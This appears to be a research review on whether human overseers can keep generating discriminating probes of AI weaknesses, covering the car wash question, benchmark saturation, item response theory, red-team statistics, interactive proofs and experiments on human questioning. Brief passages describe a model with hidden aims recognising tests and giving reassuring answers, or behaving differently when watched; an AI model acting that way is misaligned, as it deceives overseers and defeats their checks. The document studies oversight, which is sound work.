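# Can human overseers keep generating the questions that expose model weaknesses?

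## What a probing question is and why oversight depends on it

A probe is a question or task given to an AI model to find out whether it has a particular weakness. Overseers, the people responsible for judging whether a model is good enough or safe enough, learn about its faults largely through probes. Most probes teach them little, because a flawed model and a sound one would answer alike. The useful ones are discriminating probes, which a model with the weakness is likely to answer differently from a model without it. It is unclear whether people can keep producing discriminating probes as models improve.

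One very effective probing question came from a member of the public. In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that a car needed washing and the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, reports that all four recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, then put the question to 53 models ten times each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered "drive" every time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 always answered "walk".

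In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 142 everyday questions in which an unstated requirement overrules the obvious answer. Claude Opus 4.6 got 88.9% of trials right and GPT-5.2 got 85.8% (newer models have since replaced both). An overseer who saw only those totals would think the two models were nearly tied. But on questions where an object has to be at the destination, as with the car, Claude Opus 4.6 got 80.6% right and GPT-5.2 got 63.3%.

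So the overseer learns that a short distance tips GPT-5.2's answer towards walking, even where walking defeats the purpose. The overseer learns less about Claude Opus 4.6, because "drive" is the right answer but also the one a model would give if it simply favoured driving. Li and colleagues separate the two cases by changing the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash, so the car is no longer required. On 100 pairs of questions built this way, Claude Opus 4.6 respected the requirement every time it applied, but in 18% of trials it still did so after the researchers had removed it. Human raters made the same mistake about 10% of the time.

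### The four steps of probing

Someone has to decide which weakness to look for, write a question that would reveal it, know or check the right answer, and follow up on the reply. People can be good at one of these and poor at another.

Software has helped testers least with deciding what to look for, though this may have changed recently. CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported on a public red-teaming event at that year's DEF CON, a hacker convention. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail or misbehave so that its developers can fix the fault. Participants used software that sent and repeated prompts automatically. The software spared them tedium, but it could not identify which kinds of flaw to test for. Professionals sometimes get ideas for what to test from the public. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) began the set of easy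 questions in *Humanity's First Exam* by collecting social-media posts about elementary errors in newly released models.

A probing question is hard to write because the model has to fail for the right reason. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of difficult mathematical questions, requires each question to have a unique answer that nobody has a realistic chance of guessing in several tries. The difficulty must not come from computation alone. A model's failure does not count if the model took a variable named π for the number π, or had not yet learned the source material. The project accepted a question only if at most three of its five models solved it.

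The answer key comes next, the reference answer that a person or program marks the reply against. Keys are often wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of expert-level questions, found 16 with reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Wrong keys also occur in simple questions. Kelly and colleagues had 251 families of near-identical questions so simple that at least three of four people had solved the opening one. Their audit removed 115 families for ambiguity, wrong keys, grading problems or variants that had changed the task.

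Following up means asking again, rewording the question and reading the model's reasons. On a single try, 11 of Wunderlich's 53 models answered the car wash question correctly, but only five did so in all ten later runs. Perplexity's Sonar was among the 11, reasoning that walking burns calories and producing food pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the ten later runs it gave the same argument but concluded "walk" each time. Angelina Wang, an information scientist at Cornell, says in Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) that current tests are good at checking specific tasks but bad at measuring the underlying trait.

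Whether people can keep exposing model weaknesses depends on how well they choose, write and follow up on questions. Marking the answers is a separate skill, but it still matters because anyone who collects questions that models fail will also collect questions with wrong answer keys, which even a sound model fails. Automatic marking can also make a sound model appear faulty. Li and colleagues gave an AI judge the original requirement (the car must be there) and had it mark answers to altered questions, where that requirement no longer held. The judge marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong.

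### Three kinds of weakness

A model may lack an ability, have it but use it unreliably, or be fully capable but behave in ways its overseers do not want, possibly in pursuit of aims they do not know about. Overseers who expose one of these weaknesses learn fairly little about the others, and the evidence for each differs.

The natural evidence that a model lacks an ability is its failure on a hard question with a settled answer. *FrontierMat* (2026), a test based on materials research, contains 129 problems that none of five general-purpose models solved. Writing such problems takes people who know the field.

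To detect unreliability, overseers need to repeat questions instead. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 current models each of their easy questions six times, then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had an estimated rate of 92.4%, compared with 97.8% for a single try at a single question. For Claude Opus 5.5, the rates were 63.0% and 91.2%. An overseer who asked each question once would have seen only a modest gap between two good models.

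Inability and unreliability are hard to separate, though. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% correctly on all four, so when it missed a question, it usually missed it every time. Kelly and colleagues do not attribute such failures to a lack of ability, since the model can usually solve the sibling questions. But one could equally say that the model cannot read that particular picture.

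Unwanted behaviour has no ordinary answer key. The organisers of the DEF CON event defined a flaw as behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the document in which a developer describes how a model and its safeguards should behave. Agreeing with bigoted statements, explaining how to commit a crime or revealing personal data would count. Human judges worked through the weekend to assess every report by hand. Hidden aims are even harder to detect, because a model that had them and could tell a test from ordinary use (an ability known as test recognition) might give reassuring answers to the probes meant to expose them. Hard exams and riddles, such as one about a car wash, do little to prevent this.

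A single bad reply seldom shows whether a model lacked the relevant knowledge or failed to apply it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote requests with physically impossible premises, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and padded them with numbers that invite calculation. When they asked about the underlying fact again without the padding, models that had gone along with the request often got it right. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had the knowledge but the framing suppressed it. The result is less surprising if, as the abstract says, the follow-up covered replies that had already recognised the problem and complied anyway. The distinction matters to overseers because the two weaknesses need different fixes.

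### Why good probes are scarce

Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that good questions become less useful over time. They focus on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a common scoring method, used to compare models. They say a question distinguishes the best models from one another only while its difficulty is close to what those models can do, and that it does so less well the more its content has leaked. Each replacement costs more than the last because harder questions require rarer experts.

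Their model assumes that the cost rises, and the evidence for this is indirect. It comes from pay records for more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance, provided by micro1, a company that supplies such experts. The premium over ordinary earnings was about 28 percentage points higher for people working on the hardest quarter of tasks than for people working on the easiest. Because the records cover AI training and evaluation work in general, they are evidence that difficult expert judgement is expensive, but they don't measure the cost of a discriminating probe.

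Easy questions also take skilled people's time, however. Li and colleagues had 22 trained annotators review 141 candidates over three rounds to get their 100 pairs about everyday errands. Kelly and colleagues started with 321 opening questions, each of which had already made some model fail, and ended with 136.

A probing question can become less useful soon after it becomes public. Thousands of people saw or discussed the car wash question within weeks, and Li and colleagues warn that models since trained on it may score higher than their ability warrants. The usual defence is to keep questions secret. Kelly and colleagues, for example, published only 112 of their 544 questions. It is unclear how well this works. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 benchmarks and found no meaningful difference between public and private ones, but only four were private,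 so the comparison was unlikely to detect a difference. Benchmarks assembled by experts did seem to last longer.

As models improve, a test can become saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues, who measured saturation mainly by whether the top scores differ by more than chance, found 29 of the 60 benchmarks highly saturated. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on an older materials-science test, but their scores on *FrontierMat* differed by 18.7 points. Even when a test still separates models, a minority of its questions may account for most of the differences. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), twelve models answered 406 questions on Indian financial regulation. All twelve got the same 143 right and the same five wrong, so those 148 questions didn't separate any of the models. About a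 third of the questions accounted for more than two thirds of the disagreement.

These figures measure something slightly different from what an overseer needs. A benchmark has to rank existing models, whereas an overseer has to tell a flawed model from a sound one, possibly without a sound one for comparison. The five questions that all twelve models got wrong are useless for ranking, but they may be the most informative in the set if their answer keys are right. The question in the original Mastodon post was an excellent probe even though all four assistants gave the same answer. Akhtar and colleagues note that saturation can also be good news if it means that models really have mastered the task.

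### The case for optimism

There are good arguments that the scarcity of probing questions is overstated. One good question is enough to establish that a fault exists, and the person who found the car wash failure had, as far as anyone knows, no laboratory, budget or special access.

The questioner also doesn't have to be cleverer than the model, because models and people have different strengths and weaknesses. In trials by Kelly and colleagues, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models did badly at counting objects in pictures, which people found easy. As long as such differences last, ordinary people can still question strong models in areas where the models are weak.

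AI can also help write probes. An automated prober is an AI system that writes probes for another model, with or without human direction. Wu and colleagues had experts write example traps. AI systems then generated variations, tried them on a strong model, and rewrote any that failed to trap it or sounded unnatural. This produced 1,145 questions, on which the best of twelve models avoided the trap 54.8% of the time.

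The difficulty with the first argument is that overseers rarely want to know only whether a model has some fault. They also want to know what faults remain after the ones they have found, which takes many good probes that find no fault. The mismatch in abilities is real today, but it may not persist, and the weaknesses it exposes may not be the dangerous ones. In Wu and colleagues' project, the experts had already chosen the weakness and supplied the patterns, so the AI helped substantially with writing but much less with deciding what to look for.

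### What would count as keeping up

Yield, the share of probes that expose a real failure, is not enough on its own to measure how well people find weaknesses. It can fall because models have fewer faults or because questioners have become worse at finding them. A more demanding standard is that, as models get stronger, people with a similar amount of skilled time keep finding a similar share of the weaknesses that matter, and find them before the model's users do. People can use AI help and still meet this standard, as long as they direct the search and can tell a real failure from an error in the answer key.

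No single kind of evidence tests all of that. Theory can specify what makes a question informative and how many questions would be needed. Experiments on human questioners show how well people choose questions when the best choice is known, but usually in tasks much simpler than overseeing an AI model. Records from exam makers and red-team campaigns cover real attempts to expose faults in real models, but nobody knows how many faults the questioners missed. Comparisons with automated probers show whether people or automated probers find more faults. Studies in which the questioner is weaker than the model give evidence about what happens as the capability gap, the difference in general ability between the two, grows. Audits of models with planted flaws, which researchers have deliberately trained in, are the only source of evidence where anyone knows beforehand what faults there are to find.

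## Theory: what makes a question tell a sound model from a flawed one

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, puts numbers on how well a question separates one model from another. It relates the chance of a right answer to the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the question. In the two-parameter version, the chance P that a model answers correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

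where θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. The third symbol, a, is the question's discrimination: the larger it is, the more sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. Researchers estimate these numbers from a table of which models got which questions right.

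The information that one answer gives about ability is a²P(1 − P). As *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains, this is highest when P is 0.5 and close to zero when the outcome is nearly certain. Take a question with a = 1.5. If the model's ability equals the question's difficulty, the information is 2.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5625. If the model's ability is 3 units higher, P is 0.989 and the information is about 0.024. Information adds up over questions, so an overseer needs about 23 times as many of these easy questions for the same precision. A standard error of 0.3, for example, requires 20 well-matched questions or about 455 easy ones.

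At a gap of 4 units the overseer needs about 101 times as many questions, and each further unit multiplies the number by roughly 4.5. So if models improve steadily while the hardest questions people can write get no harder, the number of questions needed grows exponentially. This is probably the simplest theoretical reason to doubt that people can keep up. But b measures difficulty for models, and some questions that are hard for models, such as the car wash question, are not hard for people to write.

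### Choosing questions by their information

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used the theory to choose questions for language models. They estimated a and b for each question in six benchmarks from the results of 102 models. To test a new model, they asked one question at a time, re-estimated the model's ability after each answer, and then picked the remaining question with the most information at that estimate. They tested partly trained versions of six small and medium-sized models.

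Hofmann and colleagues tested the estimates by using them to predict each model's rank on a different benchmark of the same ability. With ten questions chosen this way, the predictions were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for plain accuracy on ten random questions. With 500 questions, the errors were nearly equal (8.3 and 9.1 places). On MMLU, a widely used exam covering many subjects, the method did better than random selection with a fiftieth of the questions.

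Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied item response theory to six safety benchmarks, treating a safe reply as a right answer. AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 prompts, but six well-chosen prompts per model ranked ten held-out models in nearly the same order as the full set did (a rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.73 for six random prompts). However, random selection did just as well on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and reached a correlation of 0.9 with fewer questions on the multiple-choice SafetyBench.

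The method can also separate models whose scores have bunched near the top. On a set of 1,000 red-teaming dialogues from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models behaved safely more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated abilities ran from 1.19 to 6.06. This doesn't fully solve saturation, because there is very little evidence behind the highest estimates, as we would expect from the formula for information. A model that scores 99.9% on 1,000 prompts has given only one unsafe reply.

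Both groups wanted to rank models using few questions, which is not quite what an overseer needs. When Spagliardi and colleagues built fixed short versions of their benchmarks, they first removed prompts on which practically all the models behaved alike, including any that every model handled unsafely. An overseer also can't treat the failure rate on the chosen questions as the model's overall failure rate. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), which applies the method to a commercial AI agent, warns that the pass rate on questions chosen for how informative they are may be quite different from the pass rate on the whole set.

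Someone also has to supply the questions. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the method assigns the maximum difficulty to every question that none of the original 102 models solved, so it cannot tell those questions apart. A new model stronger than all its predecessors will soon have only such questions left to answer. They propose continually re-estimating the difficulties with new results. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) goes further and trains an AI system to write new questions at a requested difficulty, which experts then check.

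### How much one answer can settle

An overseer often wants to test a suspicion rather than produce a ranking. The natural measure for this is expected information gain, which *Question Asking as Program Generation* (Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, 2017) defines as the reduction in uncertainty averaged over all the answers a question might get. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. Rothe and colleagues studied a version of the game Battleship in which players ask about hidden ships. In that game, "Is the blue ship larger than itself?" has an expected information gain of zero because the answer is always no.

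Suppose an overseer thinks a model is as likely to have a certain weakness as not. Let H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) be the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability p. The model has one chance of failing a pass-or-fail question if it has the weakness and another if it does not. The expected information gained from the question is H of the average of these two chances, minus the average of their H values.

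- **A good question.** A flawed model fails it 90% of the time and a sound one 10%. The average chance of failure is 50%, and H(0.5) is 1. H(0.9) and H(0.1) are both 0.469. The gain is 0.531 bits.
- **A poor question.** A flawed model fails it 10% of the time and a sound one 5%. H(0.075) is 0.3843, and the average of H(0.1) and H(0.05) is 0.3777. The gain is 0.0066 bits, about an eightieth as much.

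A question that both models fail 90% of the time has a gain of exactly zero. Somebody who counted failures would think it excellent.

The gain also depends on what the overseer already believes. If the overseer puts the chance of the weakness at only 1%, the good question's gain drops to about 0.025 bits, and seeing the model fail raises that estimate to just 8%. Questions about weaknesses the overseer already takes seriously therefore score higher, and a question about a weakness nobody has thought of scores zero. This hardly matters in Battleship, because a player can in principle list every possible board. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2024) could therefore calculate the gain of every question in *Loose LIPS Sink Ships*. People averaged 1.27 bits, and the average could exceed one bit because many questions had more than two answers. Nobody has a comparable list of the faults an AI model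 might have.

### What a failure costs

If each probe takes time t and exposes a failure with probability y (the yield), an overseer needs 1/y probes on average to find a failure, which takes time t/y. At five minutes a probe, finding a failure takes an average of 100 minutes if the yield is 5%, and 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours, if it is 0.1%.

Wrong answer keys and marking errors matter more as yield falls. If they produce a false alarm on 1% of probes, a yield of 5% means one false alarm for every five real failures. At a yield of 0.1% there are ten false alarms for every real failure, so without checking, ten out of eleven reported failures would be spurious. Checking all eleven at half an hour each adds only five and a half hours to the 83 hours.

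### What a clean record shows

Suppose an overseer asks n random questions and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. The failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, a result familiar from drug trials as the "rule of three".

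Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that gives no harmful replies to them may still have a harm rate of up to 0.57%, or one in 174. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failures in use by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. At 0.57%, a million queries would bring 5,700 failures. A model with a harm rate of one in 1,000 would get through the 520 prompts without a harmful reply 59% of the time. Bringing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, or about 30,000 for a model with a harm rate of one in 10,000.

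Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless. For common harms they are good: at a rate of one in 100, fewer than 300 clean prompts are enough. For rare ones, a clean record is nearly empty and a single failure is worth far more. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether the harm rate is one in 100,000 or half that. Kaur calculates that 520 clean prompts provide 0.004 bits of evidence and one harmful reply provides 0.996. (These bits measure how far a result shifts the odds between two hypotheses, which is not quite the same as expected information gain.)

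Even these numbers are generous, because they assume that the questions are independent of one another and resemble the ones users will ask. Test makers often write many variations on one template. If prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, Kaur's correction implies that 520 prompts give about as much information as 150 independent ones. The prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench also resembled one another over three times as closely as they resembled a sample of 9,089 real user queries. That sample covers only ordinary users. Attackers' prompts might be closer to the benchmarks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them to check against.

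### Why rare failures need directed questions

If a weakness appears in only one situation in 10,000, and the model fails half the time there, its overall failure rate is one in 20,000. An overseer who asks random questions needs about 60,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it fail, which takes 5,000 hours at five minutes each. An overseer who already suspects that kind of situation needs five questions about it for a 97% chance.

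Most of a tester's hunches can be wrong. A person with 100 hunches, one of which is right, can test them all with 500 questions. Directed questioning beats random questioning until the list reaches about 12,000 hunches. But if the right hunch is not on the list, testing the others won't expose the failure, while random questions eventually would. Finding rare failures therefore depends almost entirely on deciding what to look for, the step where software has so far helped testers least.

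Directed questions can also mislead. Red-teamers commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce harmful behaviour. Kaur argues that this is the wrong number because it leaves out how often the same procedure would succeed against an acceptable model. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. A failed campaign would then provide 3.17 bits of evidence for safety. Random testing would need about 4,400 prompts, none producing harm, to provide as much evidence that the harm rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. If the campaign would instead break the acceptable model 85% of the time, even five failed campaigns would provide only 2.92 bits. These campaign success rates are made up. To measure real ones, an overseer would have to run the same campaign on a model known to be unsafe and on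 one known to be acceptable. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build known-unsafe models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them.

An expert human red-teamer who asks 100 questions, choosing each based on the last reply, has run only one independent trial. A second trial requires starting from scratch, preferably with a different red-teamer.

### How a weak verifier can catch a strong prover

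The theoretical case for optimism comes from computer science. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes an interactive proof as a protocol in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. The verifier should accept a true statement and, whatever the prover does, reject a false one with high probability. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that, through such a protocol, a fast verifier with access to random numbers can check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take an extremely long time.

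The standard example is the sum-check protocol, which *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) credits to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. The prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial's values over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. Suppose the polynomial is g(x, y) = 3x + 2y + 5xy and all arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after dividing by 101 counts. The four values are g(0,0) = 0, g(0,1) = 2, g(1,0) = 3 and g(1,1) = 10, so the true sum is 15.

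The verifier first asks for the sum over y alone, written as a formula in x. This should be the straight line g(x,0) + g(x,1) = 11x + 2. The verifier checks that the line's values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total, then picks a random x and asks for g as a line in y with x fixed at that value. It checks that the new line's values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to the first line's value at the chosen x. Then it picks a random y and computes g at the chosen point without the prover's help, to check the second line's value there. Here is how this goes for an honest prover and for one that claims the sum is 16, when the verifier picks x = 7 and y = 2.

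| Step | Honest prover claims 15 | Dishonest prover claims 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Prover sends a line in x | 11x + 2 | 12x + 2 |
| Verifier adds its values at 0 and 1 | 2 + 13 = 15 | 2 + 14 = 16 |
| Line's value at x = 7 | 79 | 86 |
| Prover sends a line in y | 37y + 21 | 30y + 28 |
| Verifier adds its values at 0 and 1 | 21 + 58 = 79 | 28 + 58 = 86 |
| Line's value at y = 2 | 95 | 88 |
| Verifier works out g(7, 2) | 95, so accept | 95, so reject |

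The dishonest prover has to send a wrong line to pass the first check with a false total. Two different lines meet at most once, so the wrong line gives the right value for at most one of the 101 choices of x. Any other choice leaves the prover with a false value to defend in the next round, where it again has at most a 1 in 101 chance of escaping. Its chance of escaping over both rounds is therefore at most 1/101 + 1/101, or about 2%.

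In general, the chance that the verifier accepts a false sum is at most nd/q, where n is the number of variables, d is the highest power of any variable and q is the size of the number system. This bound holds however capable the prover is. The verifier could have added up the four values itself in the two-variable case, but with 30 variables there are about a billion values to add. The protocol then needs only 30 rounds and one evaluation of g. If d is 1 and q is around a billion billion, the chance of accepting a false sum is at most about 3 in 10¹⁷.

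### What open-ended questioning lacks

Sum-check works because algebra spreads an error across many points. One false total makes the prover's line wrong at 100 points out of 101, so a random challenge almost always hits a wrong point. Faults in AI models don't spread like this. A model that misbehaves in one situation in 10,000 may be faultless in the rest, in which case a random question has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the fault.

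The verifier also needs to know the right answer at the end. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) requires the verifier to be able to evaluate the polynomial at the random point. An overseer who asks a model for legal advice or a research plan may have no comparable way to tell whether the reply is right.

For hidden aims, the most serious difference seems to be that an interactive proof certifies a single statement, such as that a sum is 15, and not how the prover will behave later. Knowing that it is being tested doesn't help the dishonest prover in the example, because the sum is the same whether or not anyone is testing. A model may behave differently when it is being tested, and an overseer wants to know how it behaves when nobody is testing.

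Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, try to apply the idea to a person questioning a language model. In their example, the model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement (for example, that a speaker's two sessions do not overlap) and checks one at random against the records. With J requirements, a schedule with a conflict fails each check with probability at least 1/J, regardless of the model's arguments. Clarifying questions provide no evidence, but they can help the organiser decide what to check next.

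The guarantee is sound but requires many checks. With 100 requirements, the organiser needs 299 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, which is the rule of three again. Checking all 100 in order would take a third of the effort and leave no doubt. Random checks save work only when a false claim breaks many requirements at once. People also make mistakes. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 99.9% of the time, the chance of accepting a perfectly good schedule after 299 checks is only guaranteed to be at least about 74%, even if the model makes no mistakes.

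The classical proofs need a computation with an exact mathematical definition, so they stop working when the computation has to consult human judgement along the way. Chen and colleagues show that the proofs can be repaired if the final result would stay the same even when a small fraction of the judgements were wrong. If the result can survive errors in 1% of them, about 300 random checks will very probably catch any set of errors large enough to matter, whether the task involves ten thousand judgements or ten million. Asking several people and taking the majority view may make more tasks tolerant of error in this way. The approach doesn't help when a single error can ruin the result, as one bad clause can ruin a contract.

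Other researchers give the verifier more power. In AI debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, and the theoretical guarantees hold even when the computation consults human judgement. These guarantees require the debaters to be equally able and one of them to be truthful, which Chen and colleagues think may be unrealistic. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) builds on the fact that overseers, unlike ordinary verifiers, control the model's execution, so they can return it to an earlier state and give it a different challenge. All of these results concern whether a particular output is correct, whereas an overseer looking for unknown weaknesses has no particular output in mind.

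### One scale of ability

Real models are uneven, often strikingly so, but item response theory in its simple form gives each model a single number for ability, θ. If one number were enough, an overseer who knew a model's θ could predict its chance of success on any question whose a and b were known, and there would be no surprising weaknesses to find. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be one trait. For example, a model might refuse direct harmful requests but still obey malicious instructions hidden in a document.

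The theory can be extended to several abilities, but this makes it less clear which question is best. With one ability, the most informative question is also the one that reduces uncertainty most. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) explains that with several abilities, information becomes a matrix, and adding up what a question reveals about each ability no longer identifies the best question. The overseer has to decide which uncertainties matter. Adding abilities can also make the results worse, as Hofmann and colleagues found.

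The simple theory undervalues questions that expose strange failures. Success on the car wash question seems to depend only weakly on general ability, since it split two models that were nearly tied overall. The theory would therefore give it a low discrimination value, a, and because information depends on a², a method that picks the most informative questions would hardly ever choose it. The same mechanism also helps screen out faulty questions. Hofmann and colleagues found that questions with low discrimination often had wrong answer keys, and that their method cut the number of mislabelled questions per 100 asked from 0.75 to 0.01. But a bad answer key and a strange weakness can look much the same in a table of right and wrong answers, so somebody has to read the question to tell which it is.

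## Experiments on how well people question

Games give the clearest evidence on how well people choose questions, because a researcher can list every possible state of the game and calculate how much any question would reveal. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis did this with Battleship in *Do People Ask Good Questions?* (2018). They showed players partly revealed boards and let them ask anything about the hidden ships. Players thought of many useful questions but rarely of the best ones. But when they judged questions they had not thought of themselves, they strongly preferred the best ones.

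*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a full two-player game. A captain hunts for four ships on a board of 64 squares, taking up to 40 shots and asking up to 15 yes-or-no questions. A partner who can see the whole board answers them. Forty-two people played 126 games, earning a bonus for each hit and losing some of it for each miss. Language models then played captain on the same boards. Because partners sometimes make mistakes, the researchers assumed that one answer in ten is wrong. This limits a question's expected information gain (the average reduction in uncertainty its answer brings) to 0.531 bits.

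| Captain | Bits per question | Questions that could reveal nothing | Questions per game | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.351 | 2.8% | 8.2 | 0.615 |
| GPT-5 | 0.470 | 0.2% | 8.0 | 0.716 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 | 14.6% | 14.1 | 0.450 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.242 | 18.5% | 14.9 | 0.367 |

The targeting score combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found, and a perfect game scores 1. People got about two thirds of the possible information from each question. The best questions are equally likely to get a yes or a no. When a question yields 0.351 bits, the captain can expect the same answer about four times in five. One person's "one in the bottom left corner?" yielded only 0.12 bits, while another's "Is orange vert?" (vertical) yielded 0.52. People asked better questions than two of the models but worse ones than GPT-5. Newer models have since overtaken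 GPT-5.

The researchers improved the weaker models' questions by having each model propose up to ten and using a program to pick the most informative. This raised the information gained from Llama-4-Scout's questions from 0.242 to 0.469 bits, level with GPT-5. Overseers could copy the method by writing several candidate probes and having someone else choose among them, since people seem to be good at choosing. But the program could rank the questions only because it could generate possible boards, and overseers have no comparable way to generate a model's possible faults.

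Better questions hardly improved the weaker models' play. Llama-4-Scout's targeting score rose only from 0.367 to 0.393. When the model asked its own questions and a program used the answers to choose the shots, the score rose to 0.685. People may also have had some trouble turning answers into good shots. A program that asked no questions and always shot at the square most likely to be a hit scored 0.614, almost exactly what people scored with their eight questions. Pairs who asked more questions tended to score higher, so the questions probably helped, but people seem to have lost about as much through poor shots as they gained by asking.

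### Questions that confirm a guess

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. After each set, Wason told them whether it followed the rule. A typical student guessed "even numbers going up by two", tried sets such as 8, 10, 12, heard yes each time and confidently announced that guess as the rule. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six students were right the first time they announced a rule.

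Both rules predict a yes for the set 8, 10, 12, so it can't tell them apart, but the set 1, 2, 3 would. People testing AI models can also choose questions that fail to separate two explanations. Suppose a tester sees a model recommend walking to the car wash and suspects that short distances mislead it. The tester might ask about a tyre shop 30 metres away and then a garage 80 metres away. If the model recommends walking both times, the tester will think the suspicion is confirmed, but a model that recommended walking at any distance would have given the same answers. A question about a car wash 20 kilometres away would distinguish the two explanations.

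Klayman and Ha argued in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987) that testing the cases where you expect a yes is often sensible, especially when the thing you are looking for is rare. Testers will hardly ever find rare failures in AI models unless they ask where they expect them. This approach becomes harmful after the first failure, when the tester has to work out how far the weakness extends and what causes it.

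### Questioning a live model

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could get reliable answers from an unreliable model by talking to it. Participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam and QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. Those who could question the model did better than both people alone and the model alone. They reported asking it for specific facts and cross-examining it. If these tactics were why they did better, the result is encouraging evidence that people can catch the mistakes of a model that knows more than they do.

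Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran a similar experiment on topics that participants were unlikely to know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions, one per topic, each with two possible answers. Participants guessed, questioned an early version of GPT-3.5 and then answered again. They typically spent about seven minutes per question and weren't allowed to look anything up. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right, and gave them techniques from the earlier study, such as resetting the conversation and asking again to see whether the model contradicted itself.

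Participants were right 55% of the time before questioning the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answer every time. Recchia and colleagues had set that figure by giving each participant three questions that the model had answered correctly when asked directly and one that it had got wrong.

The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, one per participant, and people ended up with the right answer in 72 of them (38%), below the 50% expected from guessing. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also got about 100 of the other 576 questions wrong, although the model had answered all of those correctly. On average, questioning the model moved people towards its answer even when that answer was wrong, but only about half as far as when it was right, so they were somewhat sensitive to its mistakes.

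Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which people were right and the model had been wrong. In 20, the model supported the correct answer this time. Four people seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, one broke the rules by asking an outside source, one already knew the answer, and six learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the right answer from its responses to different questions, or both. Skilful questioning therefore caught the model's mistake in at most about a fifth of the 192 cases, plus any of the 20 in which a better question had prompted the correct answer.

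Those 20 conversations also make the 75% an uncertain benchmark. The model changed its answer in at least 10% of the cases where it had first been wrong. If it changed its answer equally often where it had first been right, it would have scored only about 70% if asked again, roughly the same as the participants' 71%. But correct answers may be more stable than wrong ones. If the model had corrected 10% of its wrong answers and kept all its right ones, it would have scored about 78%, and the participants would be further behind.

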